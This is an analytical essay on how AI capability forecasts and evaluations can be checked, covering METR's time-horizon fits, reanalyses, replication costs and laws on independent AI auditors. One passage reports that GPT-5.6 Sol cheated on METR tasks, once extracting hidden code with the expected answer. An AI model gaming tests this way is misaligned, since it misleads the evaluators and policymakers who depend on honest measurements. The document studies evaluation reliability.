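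The difficult decisions about disclosure concern methods and results. In its notes on evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute describes a tension between being open about methods and making it harder for others to reproduce a dangerous capability. A detailed account of how an evaluator got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions. The institute is less concerned about public benchmarks, and treats what evaluators should share as an open question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, takes a firmer view and recommends as much transparency as possible by default.

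Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators redact only the sensitive parts of a report and publish the rest. The evaluator should mark each redaction and give a general reason for it, such as security, privacy or a trade secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the complete version. A regulator could then check whether the company had removed material to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

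Sometimes the tie itself is confidential for a while. An evaluator that names the company whose unreleased model it is testing might reveal the company's plans to competitors. The evaluator could instead record the contract privately with a regulator on the day of signing and publish it when the company releases the model. In case the company never releases the model, the contract should set a date after which the evaluator can publish anyway.

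*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors adopt a rule from financial auditing that lets an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a client refuses without good reason to provide evidence. Readers could apply a milder version when a report doesn't mention who could veto it, and assume that someone could until the authors tell them otherwise.

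## What can open data and independent replication check?

A disclosure can show that a forecaster has an interest, but not whether the interest changed the forecast. To find that out, someone has to check the work. "Replication" refers to many kinds of check, which differ in cost and in which distortions they can catch.

Rerunning the code means running the original program on the original data. In a reanalysis, someone makes different analytical choices with the same data to see whether the conclusion depends on the analyst. In a replication, a separate team makes a new measurement to see whether the result recurs. Once a forecast's date arrives, anyone can also compare the forecast with what happened.

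| Check | What it requires | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The code and data | Figures that the code doesn't produce | A mistake in the method, which the code repeats |
| Reanalysis | The data | A conclusion that depends on one analyst's choices | Faulty tests, or results missing from the data |
| Replication | New tests, access to the models, and money | A lucky or slanted measurement | Assumptions that both teams share |
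| Test against events | A dated, specific forecast, and time | A forecast that was wrong for any reason | Whether bias or bad luck caused the error |

An analyst who wants an early date might leave out three models that would have made the trend look slower. Rerunning the code would give the same early date. A reanalysis would reveal the omission only if the published data included those models. A new team that measured every notable model would catch it either way, but at far greater expense.

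### What METR publishes and how it fits the curve

Outsiders have checked METR's time horizon more than most measurements in this field, because METR publishes its analysis code, each model's results on each task and a human completion time for each task. But it keeps most of the tasks private so that AI companies can't train on them. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counts 34 of the 228 tasks as public: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 in its main set, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems.

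Outsiders can therefore redo the calculation, but they can't inspect most of the tasks for unclear instructions or faulty scoring. They also can't fully check the human times, because the public file has only one figure per task, not each person's attempts.

For each model, METR chooses the values of h (the horizon) and β (the steepness) that make the model's successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-copies of one another, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of the families, tasks and attempts.

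The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80 per cent, the term in brackets is one quarter. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only 71 minutes if β is 0.6. Small errors in the steepness can therefore greatly change the 80 per cent figure.

### The mistake METR corrected in March

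Until 3 March 2026 METR's program didn't simply look for the best fit. It also subtracted a penalty for steepness, and looked for the values that maximised:

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. Here the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so their estimated horizons were too long. METR raised the setting from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, while earlier models' changed less.

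A 20 per cent fall is about a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast date by one to two months at the doubling times METR has reported. The doubling time hardly changed. In January METR put it at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. Poleg, who charts METR's later results file, gives about 188 and 129 days. The later figures also include newer models, so the correction explains only part of that small difference.

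Anyone who had rerun METR's code in February would have reproduced the published numbers, including the mistake. To find the mistake, someone had to read the code and ask whether the penalty belonged there.

### How far reasonable choices move the result

METR's note also describes how the results change when analysts make other defensible choices. It focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was the most sensitive to those choices because it had the longest horizon at the time.

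| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model a better record surprisingly lowers its horizon. METR's curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. If the model occasionally does, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50 per cent point to longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

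The human times are uncertain because people work at different speeds and because METR's staff had to estimate some of them without a successful attempt to base them on. METR calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because someone overestimated their times, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them.

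Dropping the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, whereas most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. This could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which account for nearly all of the difference. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at this kind of problem, since it also did well on similar ones elsewhere. This is plausible, but there are too few tasks to be sure.

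The gap between the first and last rows is a little over one doubling, or about five months at the doubling time since 2023. Most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons, so METR's standard method tends to favour the strongest models on its best-known figure. METR reported this itself, and many of the same alternatives raised the 80 per cent horizons, so there is little sign that METR chose the method to get a particular result. The alternatives also mostly stayed within METR's published margins of error. In an earlier note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

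### What outsiders found in the same data

METR estimates how long each task takes people by averaging the successful attempts, and it treats the result as exact. The most recent outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in that average and for people's failed attempts. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some skilled people fail. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

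An error that makes every time horizon twice as long as it should be doesn't affect how fast horizons grow, but an error that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner, and that this could change the doubling time. Testing for this requires data that METR hasn't published, which he has requested.

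Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used a model from educational testing in which tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. Under this model, METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. METR's alternative curves lengthened the same horizons by up to a factor of two. Competent analysts still disagree too widely about 80 per cent horizons for anyone to rely on them much.

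Steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off all fit the recent data about equally well, but they lead to very different futures. METR's longer record, which goes back to 2019, narrows the choice somewhat, though it can't show which shape the next few years will take. A reanalysis can therefore show how much a forecast depends on the forecaster's choice of growth curve, but it can't determine which curve is right.

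Using the same data to measure something different can change the result even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, instead of the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Human testers also fail more often on longer tasks, so this standard is easier to meet on them. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period, and would put human-level performance in roughly 2026 or 2027. Both calculations can be correct, but a reader who sees only "doubling every two months, based on METR's data" would think that METR's own trend was more than three times as fast as it is.

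### Three dates from one table

The choice of period gives analysts still more latitude. METR's January 2026 table lists three doubling times. It also lists a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. A working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, is 31.3 times as long, so the model's successors need about five doublings (log₂ 31.3 ≈ 4.97) to reach a horizon of one working month.

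| Trend | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |

These dates show how much freedom an analyst had in January. They are not a current forecast, because METR has since corrected its method and tested newer models. The first and last dates are nearly 18 months apart, and an analyst could defend any of the three. An analyst could therefore choose the first to press governments to act quickly, or the last to persuade them to wait, without altering a number. Rerunning the code would confirm whichever date the analyst had chosen.

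The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The high end and the fastest trend put a one-month horizon in October 2026, while the low end and the slowest trend put it in January 2029. October 2026 has passed, but the January task set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it could not have shown whether any model had reached that horizon.

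### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

METR came close to repeating its own measurement in January, when it enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 per cent, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks differed slightly in difficulty. About two-thirds of the enlarged set came from the old one, some of it revised, and METR chose all of the tasks. A separate team that built its own task set from scratch might well find a larger difference.

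The UK's AISI has published two things that readers could mistake for independent replication. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubled every 4.2 months, or 128 days. That is very close to METR's own figure since 2023, but because the estimate is a reanalysis of METR's measurements, the agreement is no evidence that METR's tasks or human times are sound.

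AISI also tests models on its own cybersecurity tasks. In its December 2025 trends report, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and by May newer models had exceeded its earlier trend. Because a separate team made new measurements, these results replicate the general claim that the tasks AI systems can handle are rapidly getting longer. But they don't replicate METR's specific horizons, since progress in hacking could be faster or slower than progress in programming as a whole.

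The two teams are also not fully independent of each other. AISI helps fund METR, and METR now runs its tests on Inspect, software that AISI developed. A fault in Inspect could affect both sets of results.

For a full replication, a new team would have to write a few hundred software tasks, pay skilled people to do them under timed conditions and run the leading models on them. The expense is a serious obstacle even for METR. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the METR paper admitted that they had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable margins of error. Few other organisations have a reason to pay for a second set, which is one argument for public funding.

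### A scaling law recovered from a graph

A determined outsider can sometimes reanalyse a result without being given the data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published what became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained with it. It predicts how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

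L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text were. Companies use laws like this to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, and forecasters use them to estimate how well models trained with larger budgets will perform.

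Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You, all then at Epoch AI, checked the law in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). DeepMind hadn't released its data, so they reconstructed most of the data points from a graph in its paper. They trained no new models, so despite the title, this was a reanalysis by the definitions above.

The published formula fit the recovered points poorly, and its margins of error were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu's team refitted the formula and got different values. With ten times the computing power, the original values imply a model about 2.8 times as big and 3.5 times as much text. The new values imply a model roughly 3.3 times as big and 3.1 times as much text, which agrees better with two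 other methods in DeepMind's paper.

One of the DeepMind researchers then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The mistake had no obvious benefit for DeepMind, and its competitors had been using the paper for two years. Open data would probably have exposed the error much sooner. But even a perfect reanalysis couldn't have shown whether DeepMind's training runs were typical of other companies' models, because testing that would have required training new models.

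### AI 2027's accelerating curve

The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a model that outsiders could run. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Among other things, he objected that the model's result barely depended on how capable AI was at the start, and that a graph used to present the forecast didn't show the model's curve.

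The first objection follows from the arithmetic. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 per cent less, n doublings take:

10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes T and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds 10T, however many doublings there are. If T is five months, 10 doublings take 33 months and 20 take 44. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter requires about 10 extra doublings, which delays the result by only 11 months, compared with 50 under steady growth. An analyst who chooses the accelerating curve has therefore largely chosen an early date before looking at any measurements.

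Eli Lifland, replying for the forecast's authors, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model and its description, but defended acceleration as plausible. An AI system that can do everything people can do, however long the task takes, has no finite horizon, so growth in the horizon must speed up at some point if such a system ever arrives. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or whether 10 per cent is the right figure. Because the code was open, a critic with no special access found real faults, the authors fixed some of them, and readers can see which assumption is still in dispute.

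Events have also tested the curve, with mixed results. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. In tdo's forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that the accelerating line reached four hours at the end of that year and called the measurement strong evidence against it. Another pointed out that the best score on a programming benchmark was about 75 per cent, below the scenario's forecast of 85 by the end of August. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task set in the meantime, which raised some scores, but it was still too early in August 2025 to reject the curve for good.

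A harder test is whether horizons on METR's tidy tasks predict success in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks they don't. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. By his calculation, AI systems are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap is due to his choice of measures, because he adjusts OpenAI's figures himself and extrapolates from a capabilities index where METR hasn't measured comparable horizons for the newest models.

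Naam's conclusion that progress in real work is much slower than forecast also depends on the success rate he chose. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to its September post, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figure for the longer tasks is higher than the March figure for the shorter ones, so the length of task at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run pace. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger on how far benchmarks overstate current reliability than on how fast reliability is improving. OpenAI estimates these success rates itself, from records that outsiders can't see.

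### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one set of supporting software, or harness, and 62.7 per cent with another. A harness passes information between the model and the test, and can help the model keep track of what it has already tried.

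The foundation's two scores for the model are 37 points apart. The lower score comes from its neutral Standard harness, and the higher one from a "Provider Adapter", which Live Science describes as proprietary and unavailable to OpenAI's competitors. Because the same foundation tested the same model both times, the software probably accounts for nearly all of the gap. When OpenAI's o3 got two very different scores on FrontierMath, by contrast, the model had changed between the tests.

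A buyer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may care more about the higher score. A forecaster comparing companies or plotting progress over time needs the lower one, because it is comparable with other models' scores. Mixing the two would make progress look far faster than it was. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, which is the one people remember. The foundation published both scores, which limited the damage.

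Changing the test software can change a model's score, but the size of the effect varies. When METR moved to the Inspect software, it ran five models on its original tasks under both the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. Some of these differences were due to chance. A replication team still needs to know which software the first team used, or it may mistake a difference in software for error or deception.

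### What outsiders still can't check

Publishing tasks makes them easier to check but also easier to cheat on. Once a task and its solution are online, they can end up in a company's training data, even by accident. METR asks companies not to train on its public tasks but can't enforce this. Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company can learn from public descriptions what kinds of task METR uses and train its models on similar ones. The first version of METR's task set had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. A company that improved its models on the subjects covered by a few of those tasks could have noticeably raised its time horizon.

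METR could publish old tasks after it stops using them, which would let outsiders check the scoring behind past forecasts. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the current set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost all of it. But METR would first have to replace the tasks, and it kept most of them the last time it updated the set. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

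In January, METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. The trend since 2019 therefore still relies on the original measurements for its first three models. If one of those measurements was wrong, a new team may no longer be able to run the same model to find out.

The need for a company's consent also limits what a check of a new model can cover. For a September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. In June, before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model. A second team would have needed a similar agreement, and by the time it had one, the company might have moved on to another model.

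GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. Some readers will want to count any run with cheating as a failure, while others will want to know whether the model could have done the task honestly. Outsiders can't apply their own rule without the full record of each run, and publishing those records would expose METR's private tasks.

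Companies have begun to publish more about their own progress, but often in a form that others can't reproduce. In November OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text they haven't seen. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape was an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledged it had little text to test on. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation. An outsider could settle the matter if OpenAI shared the test text and the models.

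Forecasts can also agree because they share a source. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano both published new forecasts after METR's November study of Anthropic. To the extent that both were reacting to that study, their forecasts add judgement but no new measurement.

People also move between these groups. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, also contributed to Kinniment and colleagues' update. This is not improper, since few people have the skills for this work. But a replication is more convincing when the second team has different donors and different expectations. If a team that expected slow progress built its own tasks and got METR's doubling time, that would be better evidence than another matching result from people who already expected fast progress.

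### Secure access and preregistration

Secure access lets outsiders use private data without taking a copy. An evaluator can invite a reviewer to work on an offline computer, or run the reviewer's program and send back only the totals. METR could answer ErnestScribbler's question in the second way, by running his code on the individual human times without publishing the contractors' records. A holdout set like FrontierMath's is similar in that readers get a score without seeing the problems.

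Readers have to trust the reviewer instead of checking for themselves. If the evaluator chose the reviewer, and the reviewer hopes to be invited back, the reviewer has much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator who depends on an AI company for access. It would help if someone else chose the reviewer and the reviewer could publish without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator would still need to check the results for private details, but it could agree in advance on what counts as private.

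Preregistration is meant to limit the choices analysts make after seeing the results, which secure access does little to address. Before collecting data, researchers publish their question and how they will analyse the data, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. For a time horizon, the plan would list the tasks, the test software, the computing budget, the treatment of cheating and the period for the trend. An evaluator that then dropped a disappointing model or switched from the trend since 2019 to the trend since 2024 would have to explain why.

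Preregistration works poorly on data that everyone has seen. Anyone who registers a plan today to use METR's trend since 2024 already knows that this trend gives the earliest date. The plan becomes informative only for models that METR hasn't yet measured. Forecasters can address this by registering a rule and keeping to it through several updates, even when they dislike the result.

A registered rule can turn out to be unsuitable. An evaluator might have written a sensible rule for occasional cheating and then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depended mostly on that rule. It would be foolish to keep a bad rule, but registration serves no purpose if the evaluator can change the rule without telling readers. The evaluator can report the results under both the registered rule and the new one, so readers can see how much they differ.

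For a forecast from existing data, publishing the whole range, such as all three dates from METR's January table, is usually better than registering a single choice.

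## What checks should a forecast pass before it guides policy, and who should pay for them?

Few AI forecasts have been fully replicated, but governments already use forecasts and trend data to write rules. Some of these forecasts are public. Others are used to set a number in a law or given to officials as private advice, and outsiders can hardly check them before the rules take effect.

### How forecasts reach the people who write the rules

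Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026 as SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later adjustments such as fine-tuning. Lawmakers who choose such a threshold rely on two forecasts, that the models above it will be the dangerous ones and that only a manageable number of companies will cross it.

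The growth forecast greatly affects when a company is expected to cross the threshold. Suppose a company's largest model used a tenth of the threshold. If its training runs grow fourfold each year, it will cross the threshold in 20 months. If they double each year, it will take 40 months. The Act's definition gives no evidence for the threshold. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must produce a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act, so Illinois can correct the number later, but it has no duty to test it.

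Lawmakers can get growth estimates from Epoch AI, which doesn't lobby and discusses compute thresholds when explaining why. It might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small, but it wouldn't recommend raising it. Lawmakers would make that decision, but they would still depend on the estimate. If the estimate overstated growth, they might set the threshold too high and exempt companies they meant to cover.

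Private advice is harder to check. Epoch AI's clients include Britain's science ministry, OpenAI, Google and the EU AI Office, which enforces EU rules on both companies. The client list doesn't describe the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office received a forecast or whether anyone checked it first. Consultants often advise both a regulator and the companies it regulates, and Epoch AI at least discloses that it does. The AI Office could publish the question it asked, the data behind the answer and the adviser's declared interests, even if the advice has to stay private.

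The EU also requires forecasts from companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they follow the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate and model the large-scale risks of their most advanced models with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define that phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means.

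Nuclear engineers list the ways a system can fail, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates. If a reactor loses cooling only when two pumps fail, and each fails independently one time in 100, the combined chance is one in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works poorly for AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail or the settings in which people will use it. A company therefore has to rely heavily on judgement. It could choose the scenarios, experts and assumptions, get a reassuring figure and still say it had followed the Code. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, want independent evaluation of these estimates and permanent institutions to keep the risk models up to date.

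### What climate science asks of its authors

Governments also get forecasts from scientific panels. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, does for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas the experts have full discretion over the AI report's content. This protects the AI report from governments that want a gentler or more alarming text, but it also means the experts' own interests matter more.

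The IPCC adopted a conflict of interest policy in 2011, after a review by the world's science academies recommended one. Authors and review editors declare their interests on a standard form, and others in the organisation examine the forms. An author who can't resolve a conflict has to leave, unless the IPCC decides that nobody else could make the same contribution and that it can manage the conflict. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. This definition is narrower and easier to apply than one that treats shared belief as a conflict in itself.

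The exception for irreplaceable authors would matter more in AI than in climate science because so many of the people who understand the newest models work for or depend on AI companies. If the International AI Safety Report used it often, readers would need to know who had each conflict, which chapter that person wrote, and that someone other than the writers had reviewed the declarations. A panel that summarises METR's time horizons should apply the same test to its sources, since an author without a conflict can still pass on a figure from someone who has one.

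### Most laws check companies, not forecasts

Several governments now require or encourage outside checks on AI companies. The table lists the main measures. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Must AI companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | A yearly audit of whether large developers comply with the Act's safety rules | Yes |
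| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | A way for evaluators to become state-designated IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law; applies from 2029 | Registration and independence rules for AI auditors | No, but they can use only registered auditors for the audits it covers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; a pilot programme | Up to five approved IVOs check AI products against state standards | No |
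| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025 | Independent evaluators test the most advanced models, with exceptions | Only if they sign, though the AI Act binds them anyway |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in the US Congress | Licensed IVOs assess the largest developers every six months | Yes, if it passes |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |

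Most of these measures concern audits of companies or tests of their models. None would require anyone to check the three dates that follow from METR's January table, or the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, before a minister relied on them. A consultant could sell a government a forecast of AI progress without registering as an auditor, disclosing any shares or publishing the data. The laws still matter because they determine how reliable some of the forecasters' evidence will be and whether evaluators can safely report bad news.

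Illinois's frontier AI law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require independent audits. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must name the people involved, describe their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

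But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The company can also redact trade secrets from the published report. If the state agency or the attorney general requests the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy, so they can't check whether the redactions were justified. The company must, however, describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

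The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the Act's rules, which include publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. Suppose a company's framework calls for extra security once a model can automate a month of research, and the company forecasts that this is two years away. The auditor can check that the threshold exists and that staff tested the model against it, but does not have to redo the forecast. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closer to covering forecasts, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Companies might stop publishing forecasts without that exemption, but the exemption probably also protects a company that publishes the most convenient of several reasonable dates.

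California's IVO law sets rules for evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Every year, IVOs must report any funding changes that affect their independence. An audited company can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm from its AI system, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

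The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars them from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have kept auditors and companies apart for 12 months before and after each audit. The final law generally bans relationships that would impair an auditor's independence but sets no fixed waiting period, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could therefore apply for a job at a company days after giving it a favourable report, unless the state decides that the general ban covers such a case.

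Connecticut's governor signed its pilot into law on 2 June 2026 as part of a broader consumer protection bill, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Companies that pass a check get a seal of approval and some supporting evidence for civil lawsuits. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. These details come from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. Fathom also proposed California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and has published polls showing public support for IVOs. It takes no money from AI companies, but it has a stake in the pilot's success, so it helps that the university institute will do the evaluation.

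In the EU, a company that signs the Code must have independent evaluators test its most advanced models, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow.

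The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would put the US Department of Commerce in charge of licensing evaluators, giving it some power over who does the work. The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord has no legal force, a company that disliked its auditor's findings could leave it or find another auditor.

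### A common fund for evaluators

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. To prevent this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, proposes legally requiring AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. A separately governed administrator would assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from the fund.

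The administrator would call for bids, and each evaluator would submit a plan describing the question, the methods and the evidence it needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans, then compare prices among the rest. It could also rotate evaluators so that none returned to the same company every year. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't suggest a replacement. The evaluator would earn its fee by completing agreed stages of the plan, with no bonus for a good score or for finding more faults.

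Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator conclude that there was too little evidence to judge. At present, a company may gain by withholding a document, because the evaluator can't report a problem it never saw. Publishing a result of "insufficient evidence" would make withholding less attractive.

Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. A full replication of METR's time horizon would need a second set of tasks, which the reserve could pay for. The proposal covers only evaluations of AI systems, but a lawmaker could easily extend the reserve to the measurements that forecasts depend on.

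The fees needn't be large. A levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would raise $5 million a year from a company with revenue of $50 billion, and $50,000 from one just above Illinois's $500 million threshold. It is fair to charge AI companies for replications of tests on their own models, because they profit from the models and know most about the risks. The argument is weaker for expert surveys and scenario models, which companies often don't help produce. Governments are the main users of those forecasts, so they should probably pay to check them.

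Kalkar and colleagues have their own interest in the fund they propose. Two of them organise a forum that provides shared testing methods and infrastructure, and the fund would give grants for reusable testing methods. They disclose their role in the forum, and most of their proposal would be just as sensible coming from someone else. But a legislature that adopted it should decide on the grants separately, after asking people who wouldn't be applying for them.

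Besides the fund administrator, the proposal would also need bodies to designate evaluators, certify their staff, validate their methods and settle disputes, and most of these bodies don't exist yet. A government could start with the administrator and the reserve, which address the conflict of interest most directly, and add the rest as the number of evaluators grew.

Central assignment also doesn't increase the number of qualified evaluators. If only three can test a new model, and one has a former employee of the company on its staff while another is busy, the administrator has to assign the third, which the company might have picked anyway. Evaluators would also come to depend on the administrator for most of their income. That is better than depending on the company, provided the administrator wants accurate results, but an administrator under political pressure might prefer evaluators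 who don't cause trouble.

### Who pays for checks in other fields

Kalkar and colleagues base much of their proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB collects compulsory fees from companies, and a government regulator oversees its budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which gives those auditors a reason to be lenient. A copy of the PCAOB would catch some careless or dishonest AI audits without removing that reason, so Kalkar and colleagues go further than the PCAOB does.

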